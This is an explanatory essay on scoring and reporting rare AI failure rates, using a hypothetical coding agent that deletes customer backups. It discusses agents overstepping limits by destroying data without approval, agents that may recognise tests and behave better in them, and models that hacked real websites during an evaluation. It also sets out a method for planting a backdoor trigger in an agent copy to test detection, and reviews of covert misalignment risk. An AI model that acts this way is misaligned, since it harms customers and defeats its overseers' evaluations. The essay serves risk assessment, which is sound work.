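About 3,000 finished tasks would be enough to distinguish between the two engineers' estimates. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance of at least one deletion in those tasks, and if it is 1 in a million, the chance is 0.3%. The pessimist gets the better log score if any deletion occurs, and otherwise the optimist does.

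On the same data, if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, squared error gives the wrong engineer the better score 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the log score. This is because a single deletion in 3,000 tasks is closer, in absolute terms, to 1 in a million than to 1 in 1,000.

Forecasts that are closer together take far more data to tell apart. Distinguishing one in a million from two in a million takes about 20 million tasks, enough to expect 20 deletions at the lower rate and 40 at the higher rate.

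Serafini and colleagues advise putting a confidence interval around the difference between two scores, so that "no preference" is a possible result. The company should avoid using the usual normal approximation for this interval. If the true rate is one in a million, the approximation suggests that about 200 tasks are enough to reject the pessimist's forecast, but an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 200 tasks without a deletion 82% of the time.

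### Scoring against a known rate

When researchers know the true rate, they can compare an estimate with it instead of waiting for outcomes. Three common ways of making this comparison have drawbacks for rare events.

| Loss | Formula | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (p − q)² | A tenfold error counts 100 million times as much at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion |
| Log squared error | (ln p − ln q)² | Infinite at zero, and not proper |
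| Itakura-Saito | q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 | Infinite at zero, with a fixed preference for overestimates |

The person in the first section who split their credence 99 to 1 between rates of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 had an expected rate of 1.1 in a million. Under log squared error, their best answer would be about 1.07 in 10 million, roughly a tenth as much, because averaging the logarithms of the rates minimizes the expected error. The 1% chance of the higher rate would barely affect their answer.

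In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss alongside their splitting method. For one event it is

B(q, p) = ∫ (from q to p) (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every point between q and p. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives more weight to distance near zero, and a larger α strengthens this effect. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero. An estimate of zero then gets roughly the same loss as an estimate of ε would get without the constant. In the main experiments, ε was at most 3.5 in a trillion.

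Parulekar and Liu score a method on many events by multiplying each loss by q^(α − 2 − γ) and averaging the results. With γ = 0, a tenfold error counts about equally at every rate, and a higher γ gives rarer events more weight. The table shows the weighted loss from a tenfold error with γ = 0 and ε close to zero.

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (close to the log score for rare events) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
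| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura-Saito) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 284 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. The choice can reverse the ranking of the two best methods. These are the two methods' average losses on Wu and Hilton's small models.

| Model | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | Quadratic Logit Decomposition, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
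|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

With α = 2, a few severe underestimates dominate the averages. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal strings, one of the eight input distributions, account for more than 90% of GA-AMLS's total loss. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently when Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the noisiest reference rates, though it stayed ahead when they gave extra weight to the rarest events.

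The weights also bring back part of the problem with log squared error. Parulekar and Liu argue that the weights create no incentive to misreport, since they don't depend on the estimate. This is true if the estimator knows the rate, but not always if it is uncertain. With α = 1.5 and γ = 0, the uncertain person described above would get the best expected score by answering 1.3 in 10 million, because the weights discount the case in which the rate is high. Stating the expected rate is the best answer only if the weight is the same for every event, as it is with α = 2 and γ = 0. Those settings are therefore better for scoring people, who are always uncertain about the rate. Whatever settings the company uses, it should fix them before it sees the results, so that it can't choose α to favor a particular estimator.

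Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock oppose scoring rules that deliberately punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. They want forecasters to give unbiased figures and policymakers to decide afterward how cautious to be. They describe proper rules as treating the two errors symmetrically, but the log score they recommend does not. Their worry about exaggerated forecasts applies to improper rules, but an asymmetric rule can be proper.

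### Tests with known answers

Nobody can repeat a catastrophe enough times to measure its rate, so tests of estimators have to use events that are harmless, simulated or more common.

Questions about lotteries are the simplest test for people. For example, the chance that eight dice all show a six is about 1 in 1.7 million, which could be one of the known answers in the format experiment proposed earlier if respondents have no calculator. But the rules of a lottery fully determine its odds, so doing well on these questions shows a sense of scale without showing that someone can judge an agent nobody fully understands.

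Simulated worlds can include that kind of uncertainty. Respondents might read the records of 10,000 tasks from an imaginary company, none of which ended in a deletion, and estimate the failure rate from near misses and error messages. Researchers would find the true rate by running the simulation a billion times. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock planned exercises like this for probabilities below 1%, with some worlds that correct their own disturbances and others that can run out of control. They warn that researchers have struggled for a century to get training to transfer, even between problems that differ only on the surface. Success would show that people can infer a small probability from clues in a world that works as its designers imagined.

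The best-developed test for statistical methods uses a small model that researchers have sampled billions of times. Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs per input distribution left some noise in the lowest rates. The same number of runs would cover every possible string of eight hexadecimal characters, giving exact rates for that set of inputs. To avoid tuning their method to the test, Parulekar and Liu chose its main settings using tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which need relatively few samples to measure. They finished developing the method on four input distributions before trying the other four. Success on this test shows that a method can work for probabilities of one in a billion, but only for single tokens from tiny models.

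A company can plant a failure in a copy of its own agent, using a sealed environment and dummy backups. It might train the copy to delete a backup whenever it sees a particular error message, and show that message in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. If the copy deletes a backup in 800 of 1,000 tasks with the message, the planted rate is about 8 in a million tasks. A separate team, which knows neither the message nor the rate, tries to estimate the rate. This tests whether the team can find an unfamiliar trigger, which it would not need to do if the deletions happened at random times. A team that misses the planted failure will probably miss natural ones too. Finding the planted failure is weaker evidence that the team would find natural ones, since a failure trained in on purpose may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

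The company can also use large samples to check forecasts made from small ones. Its agent publishes a password in 1 task in 2 million, or about 50 times a year. The company could give estimators one week's logs, which would contain about one such case, and ask them to forecast the rate for the year. Unlike the other tests, this one uses real customers and a real agent. The company should list the behaviors before looking at the year's logs and keep those that never occurred in the test set. If it includes only behaviors that occurred, very low estimates will look worse than they are.

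Passing any of these tests supports an estimate of a catastrophic failure only if the catastrophe would come about in a similar way to the test events. The company can also check how errors change as events get rarer. If an estimator is typically off by a factor of 2 at 1 in 1,000, by 10 at 1 in 100,000 and by 50 at 1 in 10 million, the company has good reason to distrust its estimate of 1 in a billion. If the errors stay near a factor of 2 throughout, the estimate deserves more trust, but the catastrophe could still have a cause that none of the test events shared.

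### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions won't resolve in time to score anyone. For these, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring, which gives feedback in days instead of decades. The organizers split forecasters with good track records into two teams, and each person predicts the median forecast of the other team. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Someone who expects the other team to be careful and accurate should expect its median to be near the truth, and so should submit their own best estimate.

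The main weakness is that forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, whether or not the answer they agree on is true. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of three people who forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, none of them could gain by changing only their own answer. The proposed solution is to convince everyone that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and that everyone who does the work will reach the same answer. The second assumption is hard to accept for rare AI failures, since experts' estimates can differ by several factors of ten even after months of discussion.

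Forecasters also gain nothing by using private information, such as an obscure article the other team hasn't seen. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But if each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is 95%. If only one engineer has noticed that the agent deletes backups when a disk fills up, that engineer would do best to leave this out of the forecast. The method is therefore weakest for rare failures that happen in ways few people have noticed. Forecasters may also copy the other team's known biases, make little effort or collude. Proposed safeguards include anonymous teams, written reasons and recruits who care about their reputations.

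The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from forecasts of ordinary events. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed on accuracy, one competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third got prizes at random. Median standardized error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the random-prize group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecasts, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

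This doesn't test the method on the questions where it is most needed. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on accuracy, so the people trying to match them had a target tied to real outcomes. That tie is missing when neither team's forecasts will ever be scored against the outcome. The forecasts also covered only the 5th to the 95th percentile, so no one had to judge anything rarer than 1 in 20.

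When forecasters are scored on how well they predict a panel's median, the choice of panel can also determine the best answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed each other's forecasts in four months. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A specialist who believed the 3% figure but had to predict the superforecasters' median would have done best to answer 0.38%.

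### What tournaments can say about extreme events

Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader who studies extreme events, thinks forecasting tournaments are no help with them. Taleb (2020) argued that it makes no sense to forecast a single number for a fat-tailed variable such as pandemic deaths, where rare extreme values can outweigh everything else. Taleb and two coauthors later called the superforecasting program a "masquerade". Philip Tetlock, who had helped create the program, defended it with Lu and Mellers in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022). Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023).

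Taleb's best argument is that the probability of a large loss says little about its expected size. Let X be the loss and K a threshold. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(X > K) + ∫ (from K to ∞) P(X > x) dx

Forecasters in tournaments estimate P(X > K), but when tails are fat, most of the expected loss can come from the integral. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an incident that destroys the backups of more than 1,000 customers. The first term, K × P(X > K), is then one customer a year. If the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the cube of the size, the total expected loss is 1.5 customers a year. If it falls with the power 1.1, the total is 11. With a power of 1 or less, the total is infinite in theory and limited in practice only by the number of customers. The company could not tell which of these cases it faced from the 1 in 1,000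 estimate alone, even if that estimate were exactly right.

Small errors in probability can also lead to large errors in size. If probability is inversely proportional to size raised to the power of 0.5, overestimating every probability by a factor of 2 makes the estimated incident size for a given probability four times too high.

Taleb and colleagues go too far in concluding that skill at forecasting probabilities provides no information about expected losses. The expected loss is an integral of the probabilities that the loss exceeds larger and larger sizes, so anyone who could forecast those probabilities well could calculate it.

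Nobody has shown that forecasters can estimate very small probabilities accurately, as Tetlock and colleagues admit. IARPA, the US intelligence agency that ran the forecasting tournaments, deliberately picked questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues expect the gains from their methods to shrink toward zero as events get rarer, but say nobody knows how fast. The tournaments had more than 400 questions over four years. Even if 400 of them had been about independent events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, there would have been a 67% chance that none happened.

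Tetlock's strongest point is that precautions depend on probabilities too. A government can't prepare for every disaster someone can imagine. Tetlock and colleagues mention past fears about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Choosing which threats to take seriously requires judging which are more likely, even if nobody writes down a number. Without that judgment, anyone could block a technology by describing a frightening enough disaster.

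Their illustration of how better forecasting would help doesn't carry over to very rare events. In it, superforecasters can catch half of all real threats while raising false alarms in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If only one threat in a million were real, superforecasters would still raise about 160,000 false alarms for a 50% chance of catching the real one.

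For the coding agent, the dispute matters most when one failure can spread. If each deletion affects one customer, the failure rate and the average damage are enough to calculate the expected harm. But if a faulty update could make thousands of agents delete backups on the same day, the company should ask for the probabilities of incidents that affect more than 10, 1,000 and 100,000 customers. Tetlock and colleagues also favor asking for whole distributions for questions about extreme losses. The answers would still be hard to score. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score, and that for some properties of a distribution's tail there may be no score that rewards the correct answer.

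## Combining judgment with test results and reporting the figure

The company has to decide whether to release its coding agent, and it can't score the experts' estimates against a year of customer use before then. Suppose the experts' pooled answers have a median of 1 in 1 million, with a 90% range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. The company needs to combine these estimates with its test results.

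### A mean 50 times the median

The experts' range extends a factor of 100 in each direction, so a log-normal distribution is a natural fit. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, the middle 90% extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln 100 / 1.645, or 2.80. The mean of a log-normal distribution is

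mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here e^(σ²/2) is e^3.92, or about 50. The median rate means 100 deletions in 100 million tasks, and the mean rate means 5,000.

There is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 10,000, but rates in that range account for 88% of the mean. Half of the mean comes from rates above about 1 in 400, and the chance that the true rate is that high is 0.26%. Nobody asked the experts about rates that high, so this part of the estimate comes from the shape of the curve.

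The mean is also very sensitive to overconfidence, which was common in the pipe-break study's training exercise. If the experts' range has only an 80% chance of containing the true rate, the formula gives a mean about 640 times the median, and two fifths of that mean comes from impossible rates above 100%. The company needs the mean to budget for damage and the median to know what a typical year is like, but it shouldn't trust a mean that depends this much on the far tail.

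### Updating on clean tests

To account for a test of n tasks with no failures, the company multiplies the experts' credence in each possible failure rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures at that rate, and rescales the products to add up to 100%. The table gives deletions per 100 million tasks.

| Evidence | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the rate exceeds one in a million |
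|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Experts and 10,000 clean tasks | 72 | 590 | 2,900 | 45% |
| Experts and 3 million clean tasks | 6 | 13 | 49 | 0.6% |

Passing all 10,000 tasks barely changes the median, because the experts' distribution already gave that result a 90% chance. But it cuts the mean by a factor of more than eight, because it nearly rules out the high rates that the mean depended on. A test can be worth running even if it barely changes which rates seem most plausible.

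Repeating the calculation for a panel whose answers are all ten times higher shows how much the result still depends on judgment. After 10,000 clean tasks, this panel's median is 370 deletions instead of 72, and its mean is 1,500 instead of 590. After 3 million clean tasks, its median is 12 instead of 6, and its mean is 20 instead of 13. By then the tests have removed most of the disagreement about the mean, but the medians still differ by a factor of two.

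Judgment matters most for rates well below 1/n, because an agent with such a low rate would almost always pass. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100 million would pass a test of 3 million tasks 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10 million would pass 74% of the time. A clean result hardly distinguishes between these two rates, so how much credence each gets depends on the experts' judgment.

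### Assuming less about the experts' beliefs

The experts gave three points on a curve, and the rest of the curve came from assuming a log-normal distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, uses only what the experts stated. It updates every distribution that fits those statements with the test results, then reports the worst resulting figure.

The experts' three figures divide their credence into four parts: 5% below 1 in 100 million, 45% between that and 1 in a million, 45% between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and 5% above 1 in 10,000. Within each part, the method puts all the credence on the rate that raises the final mean most. Before any tests, it puts the last 5% on an agent that deletes backups in every task. A run of 10,000 clean tasks rules out that agent, so the method moves the last 5% to a rate of about 1 in 7,800. That rate is high enough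 to raise the mean but low enough that an agent with it would have a fair chance of passing the test.

| Mean deletions per 100 million tasks | Log-normal | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Experts and 10,000 clean tasks | 590 | 2,800 |
| Experts and 3 million clean tasks | 13 | 50 |

The difference between the two methods shrinks from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of four. If the company would make the same decision at 13 deletions as at 50, it doesn't have to justify using the log-normal curve.

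The conservative method can fail if the experts state too little. If they say only that they are 95% sure the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the worst distribution puts nearly all of that 95% right at 1 in 10,000, and the mean stays there even after 3 million clean tasks. This result is absurd, because an agent with that rate would almost never pass such a test, but nothing the experts said rules it out. To avoid this, they also need to say how likely they think much lower rates are.

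### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that nobody made a serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this assumption can matter more than everything else in the estimate. A risk analysis gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is

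P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

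The gap can be far larger. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist discussing the safety of particle experiments cited probabilities below 1 in 10^40. Even if the analysis had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, and disaster had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening if it were, that would add 1 in 10^24 to the risk, which is 10^16 times as large as 1 in 10^40.

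For the coding agent, suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysis is seriously wrong, and that the failure rate in that case is 1 in 1,000. This adds 10 in a million to the mean, or 1,000 deletions a year. After 3 million clean tasks, the analysis contributes only 13 deletions a year. The total is about 1,013, and 99% of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

The error must be one that the tests could not reveal. The 3 million test tasks would have produced about 3,000 deletions if the agent failed in 1 of every 1,000. Instead, the agent may have recognized the tests, the test environment may have lacked credential mismatches, or the grader may have checked the wrong storage service. More tests of the same kind would not reduce any of these risks.

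A 90% range would barely reflect the chance of error. Including that chance multiplies the mean by nearly 80 but raises the 95th percentile only from 49 deletions to 54, because a 1% possibility lies mostly outside the range.

### Where the 1% comes from

An obvious objection is that both new numbers in this calculation are made up. With a 0.1% chance of error and a rate of 1 in 10,000, the calculation adds 10 deletions a year. With 5% and 1 in 100, it adds 50,000. A critic could block any release, or a company justify one, by choosing suitable numbers. If analysts apply the same floor to every risk, they also can no longer tell a dangerous product from a harmless one.

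Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are rarely available, but they give some evidence of how often experts make mistakes. One analysis of biomedical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation in a risk analysis. At that rate, an analysis with ten such calculations has about a 1% chance of containing at least one mistake, though many mistakes would not change the answer much.

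They also suggest splitting the chance of error into three parts: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from that theory may be inadequate, or the calculations may be wrong. For the coding agent, the theory might be that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, and the model might be that the test tasks match next year's tasks. If these assumptions fail with probabilities of 0.5% and 0.4%, and the calculations are wrong with a probability of 0.1%, the chance that everything holds is 0.995 × 0.996 × 0.999, or 99%. The remaining 1% chance of error looks optimistic when split up this way. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent recognizes tests and behaves better in them should use a much higher figure.

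The rate in case of error is harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues say. But leaving the term out is also a choice, since it sets the term to zero. I would give more weight to the complaint if the company used the sum as its only figure. When the company reports the two assumptions separately, readers can challenge them and substitute their own.

Uncertainty about an analysis can raise or lower the estimate. If an agent is estimated to edit files outside its task in 1 task in 100, a 1% chance that the true rate is 1 in 1,000 lowers the mean slightly. The chance of error raises very low estimates because nearly every alternative is higher.

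Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument reduces the chance of error. If two analyses each have a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply to two analyses that rely on the same storage logs, because an error in the logs could make both wrong.

For the coding agent, customer records are better still. Customers run 100 million tasks a year, or about 274,000 a day. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, about 274 deletions would be expected on the first day. If the company checks every backup after that day and finds none missing, rates above about 1 in 90,000 become implausible, even if the tests were flawed. A 1% chance that the rate is at that limit would add only about 11 deletions a year to the expected number. This method works because a deletion is survivable, so it can't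 be used for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

A related objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter, a sufficiently terrible imagined disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That reply is fair for the overall danger from advanced AI, but not for a specific failure with an estimated rate of one in a billion. For such a failure, the company needs some reason to think the error term is real, such as a past test that missed a problem.

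### How developers report risk

Anthropic describes the risk from its models in words. In February 2026, its *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". Because both reports call the risk "very low", a reader can't tell whether it rose by 10% or tenfold.

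Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model deliberately undermines an organization's systems or decisions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It now rates this risk "low", a change that Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents. Thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the core argument, in which Anthropic judges the risk from the covered pathways to be "very low" and then raises it to "low" because of increased uncertainty. This is close to the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, but because Anthropic gives no numbers, a reader can't see how large the allowance for error is.

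For each kind of misalignment, the argument uses its probability, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that safeguards fail, which gives 2.5%, while another might take them to mean 0.1% and 20%, which gives 0.02%. Both readings are consistent with the report, but their results differ by a factor of 125.

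The first claim is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the argument has at least a 10% chance of being unsound. The overall risk could still be very low, but only if catastrophe would be improbable even for a model with covert capabilities.

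thezvi also describes a real case of the kind of error that belongs in this term. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research and development. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the misalignment risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for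 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR had much more access for the automated research section. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

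The October review and Anthropic's report both rate the risk as low, but for different reasons. The difference matters because a risk that is low because the models lack the ability to do serious harm will rise as they improve, whereas good safeguards may keep it low. Reviewers can find such differences in written arguments but not in a bare probability. Even so, the two organizations may disagree about how low the risk is, since Anthropic could mean 1 in 10,000 and METR 1 in 100.

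### Words with numbers attached

Other fields publish numbers, such as the aviation requirement and the pipe-break estimates described earlier. The UK's National Risk Register uses categories but gives each a numerical range. In the version that Sutherland and colleagues used in their experiments, the lowest of the five categories was "less than 1 in 500" and the highest was "greater than 125 in 500".

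That scheme lets a reader check whether two assessments agree, but its lowest category is too wide for rare AI failures. The coding agent would fall in the same category whether it made one deletion a year or 100,000. A developer could extend the scale downward in factors of ten and publish it before the assessment, which would keep the developer from redefining "low" after seeing the result.

A number also lets outsiders check the arithmetic and compare the prediction with later events. If the company predicts 13 deletions in a year and customers report 200, outsiders can tell that the prediction was wrong, which they couldn't do if the company had only called the risk "very low".

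The best argument for using words instead of a number is that an estimate for something like unknown misalignment would be mostly judgment, and a precise number could make it look measured. A wide range with a stated source avoids that impression better than an adjective does. Developers may also worry that critics will quote the number without its context. They might, but if the report gives no number, readers will come up with their own.

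### How readers react to the format

The same figure can seem more or less alarming depending on how the report presents it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) used interviews and four surveys of 5,520 people in the UK to test ways of telling people their risk of dying if they caught the disease. The risks ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. A risk seemed higher when presented as a frequency out of 10,000 than as the equivalent percentage, though most effects in the study were small. The paper recommends relying mainly on percentages and adding the frequency for balance.

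The forensic clinicians described earlier also saw more risk in a frequency than in the equivalent probability. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the frightening images that frequencies evoke. "20 out of 100 patients" makes readers picture 20 violent people, which "20%" does not. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested that explanation with 226 psychologists, using vivid descriptions of the violence as well as frequencies. Both led to more cautious decisions, but only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities, so the effect seems to depend on the reader.

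The clinicians also gave lower estimates when answering in frequencies, so a company that collects estimates as frequencies and reports them only as percentages could make the risk seem smaller in two ways. None of these studies tested probabilities near one in a million, so it is unclear how large the effects would be for the coding agent, but reporting the figure in both formats is an easy precaution.

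Context can also help, especially when it concerns the same risk. Participants in the COVID-19 study found the likelihoods of unrelated risks less helpful, and Freeman and colleagues recommend describing people who face different levels of the same risk. A report on the coding agent would therefore compare a customer whose logins always work with one whose setup produces a credential mismatch in every task. This tells customers more than a comparison with the risk of being struck by lightning would, because they can find out which description fits them.

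### A completed report

The template below uses the result after 3 million clean tasks. It keeps the chance that the analysis is wrong as a separate figure because nobody expects a year with about 1,000 deletions, which is the overall mean. There will probably be fewer than 50 if the analysis is right, but there could be 100,000 if it is wrong in the way described.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes or overwrites at least one backup of a customer's data without instruction or approval, even if someone later restores it |
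| System | Version 3.1 in the company's own framework, with default permissions |
| Exposure unit | One task, from the user's instruction until the agent reports back or stops |
| Input distribution | Customers' tasks over the next twelve months, in the same proportions as last month, excluding deliberate provocation; expected volume 100 million |
| Estimate if the analysis is right | Mean: 13 out of 100 million tasks, or 0.000013%. Median: 6 out of 100 million, or 0.000006% |
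| 90% range if the analysis is right | 0.2 to 49 out of 100 million tasks |
| Chance that the analysis is seriously wrong | 1%, with an assumed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Overall mean | About 1,000 out of 100 million tasks, or 0.001% |
| Chance that the rate exceeds one in a million | 1.6%, including the chance of error |
| Source: experts | Median of one in a million and 90% range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000; individual answers attached |
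| Source: tests | 3 million tasks drawn at random from last month's, with no deletions according to the storage records |
| Source: calculation | Log-normal distribution updated on the tests; the conservative method gives a mean of 50 out of 100 million |
| Source: chance of error | Judgment; neither the 1% nor the rate of 1 in 1,000 is a measurement |
| What would raise the estimate | One deletion in the 3 million test tasks would have tripled the mean from 13 to 39. A deletion in customer use, more frequent credential mismatches, or signs that the agent recognizes tests would require a new analysis |
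| What would lower the estimate | A first day of customer use in which a check of every backup finds no deletions would nearly rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Expires | When the model, framework or default permissions change, or after twelve months |
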